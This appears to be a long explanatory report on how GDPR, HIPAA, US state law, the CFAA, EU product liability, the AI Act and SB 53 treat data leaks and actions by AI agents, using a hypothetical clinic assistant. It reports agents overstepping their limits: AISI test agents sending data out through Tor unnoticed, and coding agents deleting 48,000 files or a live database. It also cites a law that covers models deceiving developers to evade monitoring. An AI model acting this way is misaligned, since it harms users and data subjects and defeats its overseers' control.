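Owners tend to notice a deletion because it removes something they use. The rental firms would have discovered theirs on Saturday morning even if Crane had missed it. A leak is harder to notice because it leaves the original in place, and an agent that reads a file to leak it may look just like one that reads it for work. In the ShadowLeak attack, the data left from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's employer couldn't see it leave. The person harmed may be even less able to detect a leak, since a patient, for example, can't inspect a clinic's logs.

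The AISI case gives some support to this. Staff noticed the agents' activity because general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. By then, the activity had been going on for up to three days. AISI is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour that went unnoticed.

Meta's exposure, by contrast, lasted two hours, and a handful of cases can't establish how long a typical leak lasts. Deletions can also go unnoticed for years, for instance in an archive that nobody opens. But whoever opens the archive will find the files missing, while a patient may never learn that their diagnosis leaked.

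## How does the law treat sensitive data that an AI system reveals?

Data protection law often requires a clinic to tell a patient that her diagnosis has leaked, because she may never find out on her own. The clinic's duties begin well before any leak. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, regulates personal data according to its type and the purpose of its use, and an organisation can break the rules without anyone being harmed. The GDPR's definition of a data breach also covers more than leaks, so an assistant that deletes patient records can cause a breach without revealing anything. US law mostly protects narrower classes of data, and most of its breach rules apply only when someone obtains the information.

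### Duties that come before any leak

Under the GDPR, personal data is any information about an identifiable person. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and a firm that handles it on the controller's behalf is a processor. The clinic is the controller of its patients' records. A company that runs the assistant for the clinic would normally be a processor.

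Article 5 sets out the basic principles. Purpose limitation means that the clinic must collect data for specific, stated purposes and must not use it in ways that are incompatible with them. Data minimisation means that the data must be limited to what those purposes require, which is roughly the rule of least privilege applied to reading. If the assistant only has to rebook Dr Lind's patients but its search returns their full medical notes, the clinic has probably already broken the minimisation rule, even if nobody reads the notes.

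Purpose limitation also covers how the recipient uses the information, which Nissenbaum's five parameters leave out. If the receptionist learns of a biopsy while booking a room, the clinic can't use that information to sell the patient insurance.

Article 9 prohibits the use of "special category" data, which reveals things like ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, or which concerns a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation. The category also includes genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. There are ten exceptions, and a clinic can usually rely on the one for medical care, as long as the people responsible for the data have a duty of professional secrecy. Health data includes information about care that reveals something about a person's health, so an oncologist's list of names and appointment times may well qualify.

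Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the cost and what is technically possible. It lists confidentiality, integrity and availability, as well as the ability to restore data promptly after an incident. A clinic may therefore be violating Article 32 if the assistant can delete its only backup, even if the assistant has not deleted anything.

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to create a high risk, particularly with new technology. The clinic has to describe its plans for the data, judge whether they are necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to patients and list its safeguards. Large-scale use of special category data always requires an assessment, which would cover a hospital. A small clinic might fall outside that rule, but the general high-risk rule would still apply to it. If the assessment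 finds a high risk that the clinic cannot reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before it starts.

A data breach is not necessarily an infringement of the GDPR, according to *Personal data breaches* (2025) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection regulators. A clinic could take sensible precautions and still suffer a leak without having broken the law. Careless handling of data can also break the law even if nothing ever leaks.

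### A deletion can be a data breach

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The definition covers accidents as well as unlawful acts.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) sort personal data breaches into three types. A confidentiality breach is an unauthorised or accidental disclosure of data or access to it, an integrity breach is an unauthorised or accidental alteration, and an availability breach is a loss of access to data or its destruction, for example by accidental deletion. One event can be all three. The European definition therefore covers disclosure harms and also many action harms, provided that the agent's action affects personal data.

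If the clinic has given its assistant permission to delete records and the assistant deletes the wrong ones, this is very likely a "breach of security", although someone could argue that no security failed. The EDPB explains in a footnote that a security incident doesn't need an outside attacker and can come from an organisation's own handling of data.

Mistaken cancellations are harder to classify. When the assistant picks the wrong Dr Lind, it accidentally alters personal data, which may be an integrity breach. But a receptionist can make the same mistake by clicking on the wrong name, and a regulator might treat both cases as failures of accuracy, another Article 5 principle, rather than of security.

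This table applies the definition to some mistakes the assistant could make. The entries are judgements, and a regulator with all the facts could judge differently.

| What the assistant does | Type of breach | Tell the regulator? | Tell the patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails Maria Holt's biopsy result to another patient | Confidentiality | Yes | Very probably |
| Shows the receptionist a diagnosis that clinic rules bar her from seeing | Confidentiality | Probably not, if she keeps it to herself | Probably not |
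| Deletes records, which staff restore within minutes | Availability | Probably not | No |
| Deletes records, and patients miss treatment | Availability | Yes | Yes |
| Cancels the wrong Dr Lind's appointments | Integrity, arguably | If the delay could hurt someone | If the risk is high |
| Pays a supplier's invoice twice | None | No | No |

The last row is not a personal data breach, because the clinic has lost money but nothing has happened to anyone's personal data. The 48,000 files that Claude Code deleted belonged to a software project, so that loss was probably not a personal data breach either. PocketOS lost its customers' rental bookings, which name people. If the GDPR had applied, PocketOS would have been a processor and would have had to alert the rental firms without undue delay.

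### Who must be told, and how soon

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, the controller has 72 hours from becoming aware of a breach to notify its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A late notice must explain the delay. The notice must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records were affected, the likely consequences, and what the controller is doing in response. If facts are missing, the controller can send them later. It must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people as well if the risk to them is high.

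The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as amended for the UK, keeps the 72-hour limit for reporting a personal data breach and requires the report to go to the Information Commissioner.

An example from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) shows how regulators weigh risk. Criminals encrypted much of a hospital's data. An investigation confirmed that they had not taken any of it, and the hospital could restore the data from a backup in a few days. The breach still belonged in the most serious class, and the hospital had to notify both the regulator and the patients, because it had postponed or cancelled operations in the meantime. An agent that wiped the same records by mistake would create much the same risk for the patients.

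In the other example, a human insurance agent received a spreadsheet that let him see details of about two dozen customers who were not his. The file contained no sensitive data. He was bound by professional secrecy, reported the error at once and confirmed in writing that he had deleted the file. The company did not have to notify anyone. The law can therefore treat a leak as less serious than a deletion, depending on who received the data and what they did next.

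The law does not require the clinic to tell patients about the breach if it had encrypted the data, or if it has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to materialise. Changing a leaked password in time might meet the second condition, but probably no step could meet it for a leaked biopsy result.

Hidden leaks are a bigger weakness, because the GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach starts only when the controller becomes aware of it. The controller might never notice a leak caused by a flaw like EchoLeak. The EDPB says the GDPR calls for organisations to have the means to detect breaches promptly, but that is difficult when a leak looks like ordinary work.

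The EU may soon relax the reporting rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and the member states agreed on their negotiating position the following October, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* says the Commission's version would extend the deadline to 96 hours and focus on higher-risk incidents. The member states want the same deadline and would require a report to the regulator only when the risk is high, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). This would raise the threshold for telling the regulator to match the one for telling patients, so regulators would probably hear about fewer of the smaller mistakes that agents make. None of this is law yet, and Parliament expects to settle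 its position in February 2027.

The member states' text would also allow health data to remain in a model's training data only as an incidental leftover. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The status of pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would depend on the recipient. KIberblick explains that such data would not count as personal for an outsider who could not identify the people in it, but would count again once that outsider passed it to someone who could. A list of test results by patient number would therefore be personal data for some recipients but not others, which is close to what contextual integrity would suggest.

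### What the UK regulator said about agents

In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents and data protection (Inside Privacy, *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*). The report is not formal guidance. In *Next steps*, the ICO describes it as early thinking on speculative opportunities and risks, and says it should not be read as a statement of what the regulator expects. The underlying data protection duties are still law, and the ICO is preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions that will affect agents.

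Organisations may define their purposes too broadly, because nobody knows in advance everything a general-purpose agent will do. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* calls for a clear purpose at each stage of development and use. The clinic might give its purpose as "to help staff with their work", which would permit almost any use and exclude no data. "To rebook patients when a doctor is away" is much more useful because it implies that the assistant needs names, times and telephone numbers but not test results.

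When an agent's purpose is vague, it ends up with access to more data than it needs. The ICO says organisations should not let an agent see information just because it might be useful one day. Some of the people it consulted wanted users to choose at the start what an agent could see, perhaps allowing more once it had proved reliable. Others preferred to give agents wider access from the start, since context helps them work better and personalise their results. The ICO acknowledges the disagreement and doesn't say exactly how much access is acceptable, but it says the law allows only the personal information needed for the stated purpose. It suggests masking personal details or having the agent ask a person before opening them, and compares these controls to least privilege.

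An agent may also infer special category data that nobody gave it. For example, an agent that books a team dinner could infer a colleague's religion from what she never orders. If the agent uses that inference to make a decision, the employer needs a legal basis under Article 9, even though the employer never asked about religion. The ICO advises organisations to check whether their agent could make such inferences and, if so, either to find a valid legal basis and tell people, or to restrict the agent through technical measures. It warns that explicit consent may be hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice.

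An access list can't solve this by itself. The clinic could block the assistant from the medical notes and still let it see that a patient visits an oncologist every three weeks.

The ICO says that an agent is not a legal entity and that the organisations using it can't pass the blame to it. It is less clear about how to divide the blame among those organisations. Its summary lists working out who is a controller and who is a processor along the supply chain as one of the new risks that agents bring. The clinic's assistant might rely on a software firm, a model company and the supplier of the messaging tool. Each may see patient data, and some may have a say in how it is used. Under the GDPR, whoever decides the purposes and means of processing is a controller, and a processor that starts deciding them for itself becomes one. If the model company kept patients' messages to train its next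 model, it would be pursuing a purpose of its own. This test is harder to apply when an agent picks a tool, and with it a new recipient of the data, in the middle of a task.

The ICO also expects suppliers to make sure an agent is suitable for their customers before selling it, because members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern one themselves. It stresses that organisations control whether to deploy an agent, even if they can't fully control what it does afterwards.

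### Private messages and AI training

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead GDPR regulator for several of the largest technology companies. In September 2026, it expected more cases involving agents, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). On 4 December, the DPC (2026) disclosed that several companies had planned to train their models on material from people's private messages, obtained through agents and similar tools. After talks with the regulator, the companies promised not to.

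The DPC considers that such training does not comply with the GDPR. It was concerned about the people users correspond with as well as the users themselves. Someone who writes to a friend about her illness probably doesn't know that the friend has connected an agent to his email, and she hasn't agreed to anything. The DPC also got several companies to commit not to train on special category data, and says its talks on this and other issues are continuing.

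The regulator intervened because it objected to the planned use, although it did not allege that anyone had leaked a message. The statement announced no fines and dealt specifically with training, so it offers little help to a clinic whose assistant has emailed a record to the wrong address.

### Health data in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Its best-known privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), covers health insurers, the clearing houses that process their claims, and healthcare providers that send certain transactions, such as insurance claims, electronically. It also covers "business associates", contractors that handle patient data for these organizations. An American clinic that files claims electronically would fall under HIPAA, and so would the company that runs its AI assistant.

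HIPAA's protection depends on who holds the data. When a patient downloads her records and gives them to a personal agent, HIPAA usually does not cover the company's copy, because the company behind the agent is usually neither a provider nor a business associate. The GDPR would still treat that copy as special category data.

Three sets of federal regulations contain the main duties. The Privacy Rule forbids the clinic to use or disclose identifiable health information unless the rule permits it or the patient authorises it. For most purposes, the clinic must also limit what it uses and discloses to the minimum necessary, and work out which staff need which kinds of information. This limit resembles the GDPR's minimisation principle, but it does not apply to disclosures to another provider for treatment. The Security Rule requires safeguards for the confidentiality, integrity and availability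 of electronic records, including a backup plan.

US law departs most from the European approach in the Breach Notification Rule. The rule defines a breach as the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information in a way that the Privacy Rule doesn't allow and that compromises its security or privacy. The definition does not mention destruction, loss or alteration. If the assistant emails Holt's biopsy result to another patient, the clinic must presume a breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. It has to consider how sensitive the information was, who received it, whether that person saw it, and how far the clinic has reduced the risk.

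If the assistant deletes the result instead, the deletion could be a "security incident" under the Security Rule, because that term includes unauthorised destruction. The clinic would then have to respond to it and document it, and an outside company running the assistant would have to report it to the clinic. But if nobody improperly obtained, viewed or used the result, the breach rule probably doesn't require the clinic to tell Holt or the government.

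The US health department said in 2016, however, that ransomware normally counts as a breach because the attackers have taken control of the data. An American hospital in the EDPB's first example would therefore probably have to notify too, but because outsiders had acquired its records, not because patients had missed their operations. That reason would not apply if the hospital's own agent wiped the records, since no outsider would have acquired them.

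HIPAA also does not count it as a breach when a staff member sees information unintentionally, in good faith and within the scope of her authority, and does nothing improper with it. The receptionist who glimpses a diagnosis in the assistant's reply may well fit this exception.

The clinic has up to 60 days after discovering the breach to tell patients, while the GDPR allows 72 hours to tell the regulator. If the breach affects 500 people or more, the clinic must also notify the health department within those 60 days. It can report smaller breaches annually. The American rule is stricter in one respect, because the 60 days start when the clinic would have known of the breach with reasonable diligence, even if it didn't know.

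### Money, state laws and the Federal Trade Commission

A federal law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, covers financial data. Financial firms must keep customers' personal information secure. They generally also have to tell customers how they share it and let them opt out before passing it to unaffiliated companies, with many exceptions. Lenders and other non-bank firms supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, must report within 30 days if someone acquires the unencrypted information of at least 500 customers without authorisation. They would not have to make that report if an agent only deleted those customers' files.

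Banks are a partial exception to the American focus on disclosure. A rule that took effect in 2022 requires them to tell their federal regulator within 36 hours about a computer incident that seriously disrupts their business, even if it is a deletion or an outage that leaks no data.

Every US state has a breach law too. California's, which was the first, applies when someone acquires computerised personal information without authority. It covers only a name together with an item from a list, such as a social security number, medical information or an account number with its access code, or else a username with its password. If a bank's chatbot told one customer another's balance, it would have disclosed personal data under the GDPR, but a balance alone is not on California's list. Some states, including New York, also count unauthorised access, so there can be a breach even if the person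 who saw the data didn't copy it. California and many other states have since passed broader privacy laws that limit what companies may collect and why, with exemptions that vary by state.

| Rule | Data covered | What triggers a notice | Does an accidental deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Any information about an identifiable person | Destruction, loss, alteration, disclosure or access that creates a risk | Yes, if it puts people at risk |
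| HIPAA breach rule | Unencrypted health information held by providers, insurers and their contractors | Improper acquisition, access, use or disclosure | Probably not |
| FTC rule for non-bank financial firms | Unencrypted customer information | Unauthorised acquisition affecting 500 or more customers | No |
| California breach law | A name with a listed item, or a login with its password | Unauthorised acquisition | No |

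The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers companies that keep personal health records for consumers but fall outside HIPAA, and it might cover an agent that gathers a user's records from several sources. The rule also applies when the company itself discloses data without the user's permission. In 2023 the FTC used the rule against GoodRx, a company that helps people find cheaper medicines, for sharing users' health information with advertising platforms. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

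The FTC also relies on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A company deceives customers if, for example, it promises that its agent will keep messages private and then shares them. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. This power isn't limited to listed types of data, but the unfairness test requires actual or likely injury, unlike the GDPR's minimisation rule. The test doesn't require a disclosure, so the FTC could also use it against a company whose agent deleted customers' photographs or spent their money without permission.

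## How does the law treat actions that an AI system takes?

Which law applies to an AI agent's action depends mostly on what the agent did. Data protection law gives duties to anyone who holds a certain kind of information, but no comparable body of law applies simply because an AI agent acted. If the clinic's assistant orders the wrong supplies, contract law applies. If it enters another company's system, the rules on computer misuse apply, and if it refuses a patient an appointment, the European rules on automated decisions may apply. The main exceptions to this pattern are recent: the EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by what people use them for, and a California statute covers AI harm of every kind.

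In ordinary legal usage, an agent is a person or company that acts for someone else. Courts don't treat a program as a person, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. It can't owe money, sue or be sued, so some person or company has to be legally responsible for its mistakes, and most disputes are about who that is.

### Orders and contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every U.S. state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts or responds to transactions without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew the terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 has a similar rule but requires the program's action to be "legally attributable" to the person the contract would bind.

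If a clinic's AI assistant accepts a supplier's offer of 500 boxes of gloves, the clinic can't get out of the deal just because no human saw the order. The case is harder if the clinic had told the assistant to spend no more than $100. When an employee goes beyond her instructions, her employer generally has to honour the deal if the employer gave the supplier good reason to think she had permission. A court would probably reason in much the same way about software. A supplier can rarely see what is in an agent's prompt, so an order over the limit can still bind the clinic.

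The 1999 act's rule on mistakes protects people who deal with someone else's machine. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website can cancel if the site gave her no chance to catch the error, as long as she reports it promptly, returns the goods and hasn't benefited from them. When the clinic's own assistant makes the same mistake, the clinic has to rely on the general law of mistake. It would usually have to show that the supplier knew or should have known of the error, or that enforcing the order would be grossly unfair. An order for 50,000 boxes from a clinic with two doctors might pass that test, but an order for 500 probably wouldn't.

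That test depends on what somebody knew, which makes it hard to apply when both sides are programs. Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange let a trading firm's program sell at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. The majority looked at what the firm's programmer had known, because the program only did what he had written. An agent built on a language model doesn't follow fixed rules, so a court would find it much harder to decide whose knowledge counts.

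European consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so someone whose agent buys the wrong television can usually send it back. This right doesn't cover businesses, such as clinics.

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerned false information rather than an action by the AI. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, when in fact he had to apply before flying. According to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees.

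Moffatt v. Air Canada is weaker authority on AI agents than its fame suggests. Moffatt acted on a chatbot's bad advice, so his loss was neither a disclosure harm nor an action harm, and the small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts. But its reasoning extends fairly easily to agents. If an airline can't deny responsibility for what its chatbot tells a customer, it would have even more trouble denying responsibility for a booking that its software made.

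### Access to other companies' systems

An agent that shops for its user has to enter systems that belong to someone else. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 prohibits access to a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity under it because Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had already told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the shop. Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon identify and block it.

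In March 2026, a federal judge in California barred Perplexity from letting its users run the assistant on Amazon's site while the case continued. She found that the assistant probably lacked authorisation because Amazon had refused it, regardless of what the user had allowed (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026).

On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*, the court held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA because it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the help of Perplexity's tool. The institute had filed a brief against Amazon's reading of the law. According to the opinion, excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots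 on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. The court concluded that the assistant can't work entirely on its own.

The ruling does not settle the matter for every agent. It concerned a temporary order, and the case has gone back to the lower court (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It also depends on how Comet works. OpenAI's Dots run on cloud machines and keep going after the user has left, so a court might decide that the company behind such an agent is the one accessing the site. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* also suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service, which would make these disputes about contract rather than hacking.

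The dispute also shows that two parties may have a say in what an agent is allowed to do. Li and Zhao define granted authority by what the user permits, but Amazon objected to an assistant that was doing what its users wanted.

The CFAA covers damage to computers as well as access. It defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, which is close to the computer-security half of action harm. However, damage violates the act only if someone caused it on purpose or accessed the computer without authorisation. The PocketOS agent used a working token and nobody intended the deletion, so the deletion very probably did not violate the act. Using valid access for the wrong purpose is usually not a violation either. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court cleared a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for money, because his job gave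 him access to it. On this reading, much over-privilege by agents falls outside the act.

### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR limits decisions that software makes alone and that have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with her, a law authorises them, or she has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, she still has the right to have a human step in, to give her side and to contest the decision. Decisions that use special category data, such as health data, require her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

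Suppose the clinic's assistant cancels all six of Dr Lind's appointments at the receptionist's request. Article 22 probably doesn't apply, since the receptionist made the decision. But if she asks it to find another doctor for the two most urgent patients and cancel the rest, the assistant decides who gets care that day. European regulators consider that effects on access to health services can be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, and the assistant would also be using health data.

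The clinic can avoid the problem by having a person decide, but that person has to do more than click "approve". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an assistant that can only answer questions could fall under Article 22 if staff always follow its ranking of patients. But deleting a patient's record by mistake is not a decision about the patient, so Article 22 covers only a small part of action harm.

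The UK loosened its limits on fully automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows most of these decisions, with safeguards, but keeps the tighter limits for those that rely on special category data.

### Who pays for damage?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and products that reached the market before then stay under the old rules. The original text said "after 9 December", which the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed to "after 8 December". EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law.

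A person who claims under the directive must prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her damage. She doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume it once she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. It can't exclude its liability by contract. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its aims, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

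The directive separates the two kinds of harm sharply. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Its recitals distinguish destroyed data from leaked data and leave compensation for leaks to the GDPR. Neither a privacy violation nor a purely financial loss triggers liability under the directive by itself.

However, only people, not companies, can claim under the rule on data, and the data must not serve any professional purpose. The directive covers damage to a laptop that its owner uses for both work and home, but not to a file that she uses for both. If someone can restore a deleted personal file for free, for example from a backup, there is usually no loss to compensate. If they have to pay to restore it, they can claim the cost.

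| What the agent does | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Deletes a user's family photographs, with no backup | Yes, if the product was defective |
| Deletes the same photographs, with a free backup | Probably not, because nothing is lost |
| Deletes a company's live database, as at PocketOS | No, because the data served a business |
| Pays an invoice twice | No, because the loss is purely financial |
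| Cancels a patient's appointment, and her illness gets worse | Possibly, as personal injury, if a defect caused it |
| Emails a diagnosis to a stranger | Not by itself |

The patient in the last row could claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which covers distress as well as financial loss. The clinic would have to pay unless it proved that it was not responsible in any way. If the leak caused a medically recognised psychological illness, she could perhaps also claim for personal injury under the directive.

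Businesses mostly have to rely on contracts and the law of negligence. Software contracts often cap what the supplier owes, and American courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence. A firm that loses a week's income because a supplier's agent deleted its bookings may therefore recover very little. A third party, such as the GitHub maintainer in the AISI case, has no contract to rely on.

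The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, and it applies equally to a leak, a deletion and bad advice. It doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove her case, and the defendant can offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. If someone sued over a deletion like the one at PocketOS, the company behind the coding tool couldn't argue that the agent acted autonomously, but it could still blame the hosting company for not asking for confirmation.

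The immediate effect is probably small, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. To address this concern, the final text lists the evidence a defendant may still present.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

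Liability rules apply once someone has suffered damage, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties in advance, mostly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or rank emergency patients. Whether a system is high-risk depends chiefly on its purpose, so an agent doesn't become high-risk because it can delete a database. The clinic's booking assistant probably isn't high-risk unless the clinic uses it to rank emergency patients.

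Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to someone with the right training and authority. A stop button is little use against a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, so effective oversight probably has to include approving certain actions in advance, although Article 14 doesn't explicitly require this.

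None of these duties apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, postponed them. They will apply to high-risk systems in areas like hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

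The duty to report serious incidents formally took effect with most of the act on 2 August 2026, because it is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have not started to apply, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

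- death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident to the authority that supervises AI products in the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* generally allows 15 days from when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation that affects people across several countries. The article does not require anyone to tell the victims.

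Whether a deletion counts as a serious incident depends heavily on whether someone can undo it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a disruption as irreversible if, for example, it destroys patient data that nobody can reliably restore. If an agent wiped a hospital's records and staff restored them two days later, the disruption would not be irreversible, but it would still be a serious incident if a patient was seriously harmed in the meantime. A leak would count only if it qualified as a breach of fundamental rights, and the draft limits that category to significant interference on a large scale.

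The draft's test for property damage doesn't work well for data. One of its criteria is that the damage should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price, but a firm's own database has no purchase price. The Commission had not published a final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. That duty has applied since August 2025, so it is the one more likely to matter for today's agents.

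### Incident reports in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents.

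California's definition covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, which in outline means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
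- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

New York's definition, after amendments, closely follows California's.

An ordinary database deletion meets neither definition. The PocketOS deletion hurt nobody, and the loss would have been far below a billion dollars even if the company had never recovered its data. A deletion could qualify if it injured someone after the developer had lost control of the model, for example by wiping hospital records during an operation. Ordinary leaks don't qualify either, because the provision on stolen data covers the model's weights, not customers' records. The laws also put the duty on the model's developer, so in the PocketOS case they could have applied only to Anthropic, not to the coding tool's maker, the hosting company or PocketOS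 itself.

### Singapore's guidance on agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is the document that comes closest to treating agents' actions as a subject of their own. IMDA published version 1.5 in May 2026 and updated it in June. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, described the framework as guidance for organisations when it announced the first version in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and an organisation breaks no law by ignoring it.

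IMDA distinguishes what an agent's tools and permissions let it do from how much it decides for itself. It also distinguishes between agents that can only read data and those that can also write it. An agent's mistakes are likely to be more severe if it can see sensitive data, reach outside systems, take many kinds of action, or make changes that are hard to reverse. Mistakes are more likely if the agent has more autonomy, a more complex task, or more contact with untrusted systems. IMDA gives scheduling a meeting as an example of an easily reversible action and contrasts it with emailing an outsider.

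The framework lists five kinds of harm: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems. The first two are close to failures of competence and restraint in Li and Zhao's scheme. Data breaches include wrongly altering sensitive data as well as exposing it, much as they do under the GDPR.

One of IMDA's case studies shows how hard it can be to judge whether an action is reversible. Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests into three tiers. Its agent handles the lowest tier, about 60 per cent of requests, without an engineer because Dayos considers every action in that tier reversible. An engineer approves each fix in the middle tier, and the agent doesn't handle the highest, which includes security changes. But the lowest tier includes requests for access. If the agent lets an employee into files she should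 not see, Dayos can withdraw her access, but she will still know what she has read. Dayos may mean only routine access requests, since it puts changes to permissions in the highest tier.

### How the rules compare with data law

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Who must hear | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach that puts people at risk | 72 hours for the regulator | The regulator, and the people affected if the risk is high | The controller or processor, including for distress |
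| Product Liability Directive | Listed kinds of damage from a defective product | None, but victims generally have three years to sue | Nobody | Usually the manufacturer |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | 15, 10 or 2 days | The national authority | Nobody, though fines are possible |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | State authorities | Nobody, though fines are possible |
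| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | Nobody, though fines are possible |

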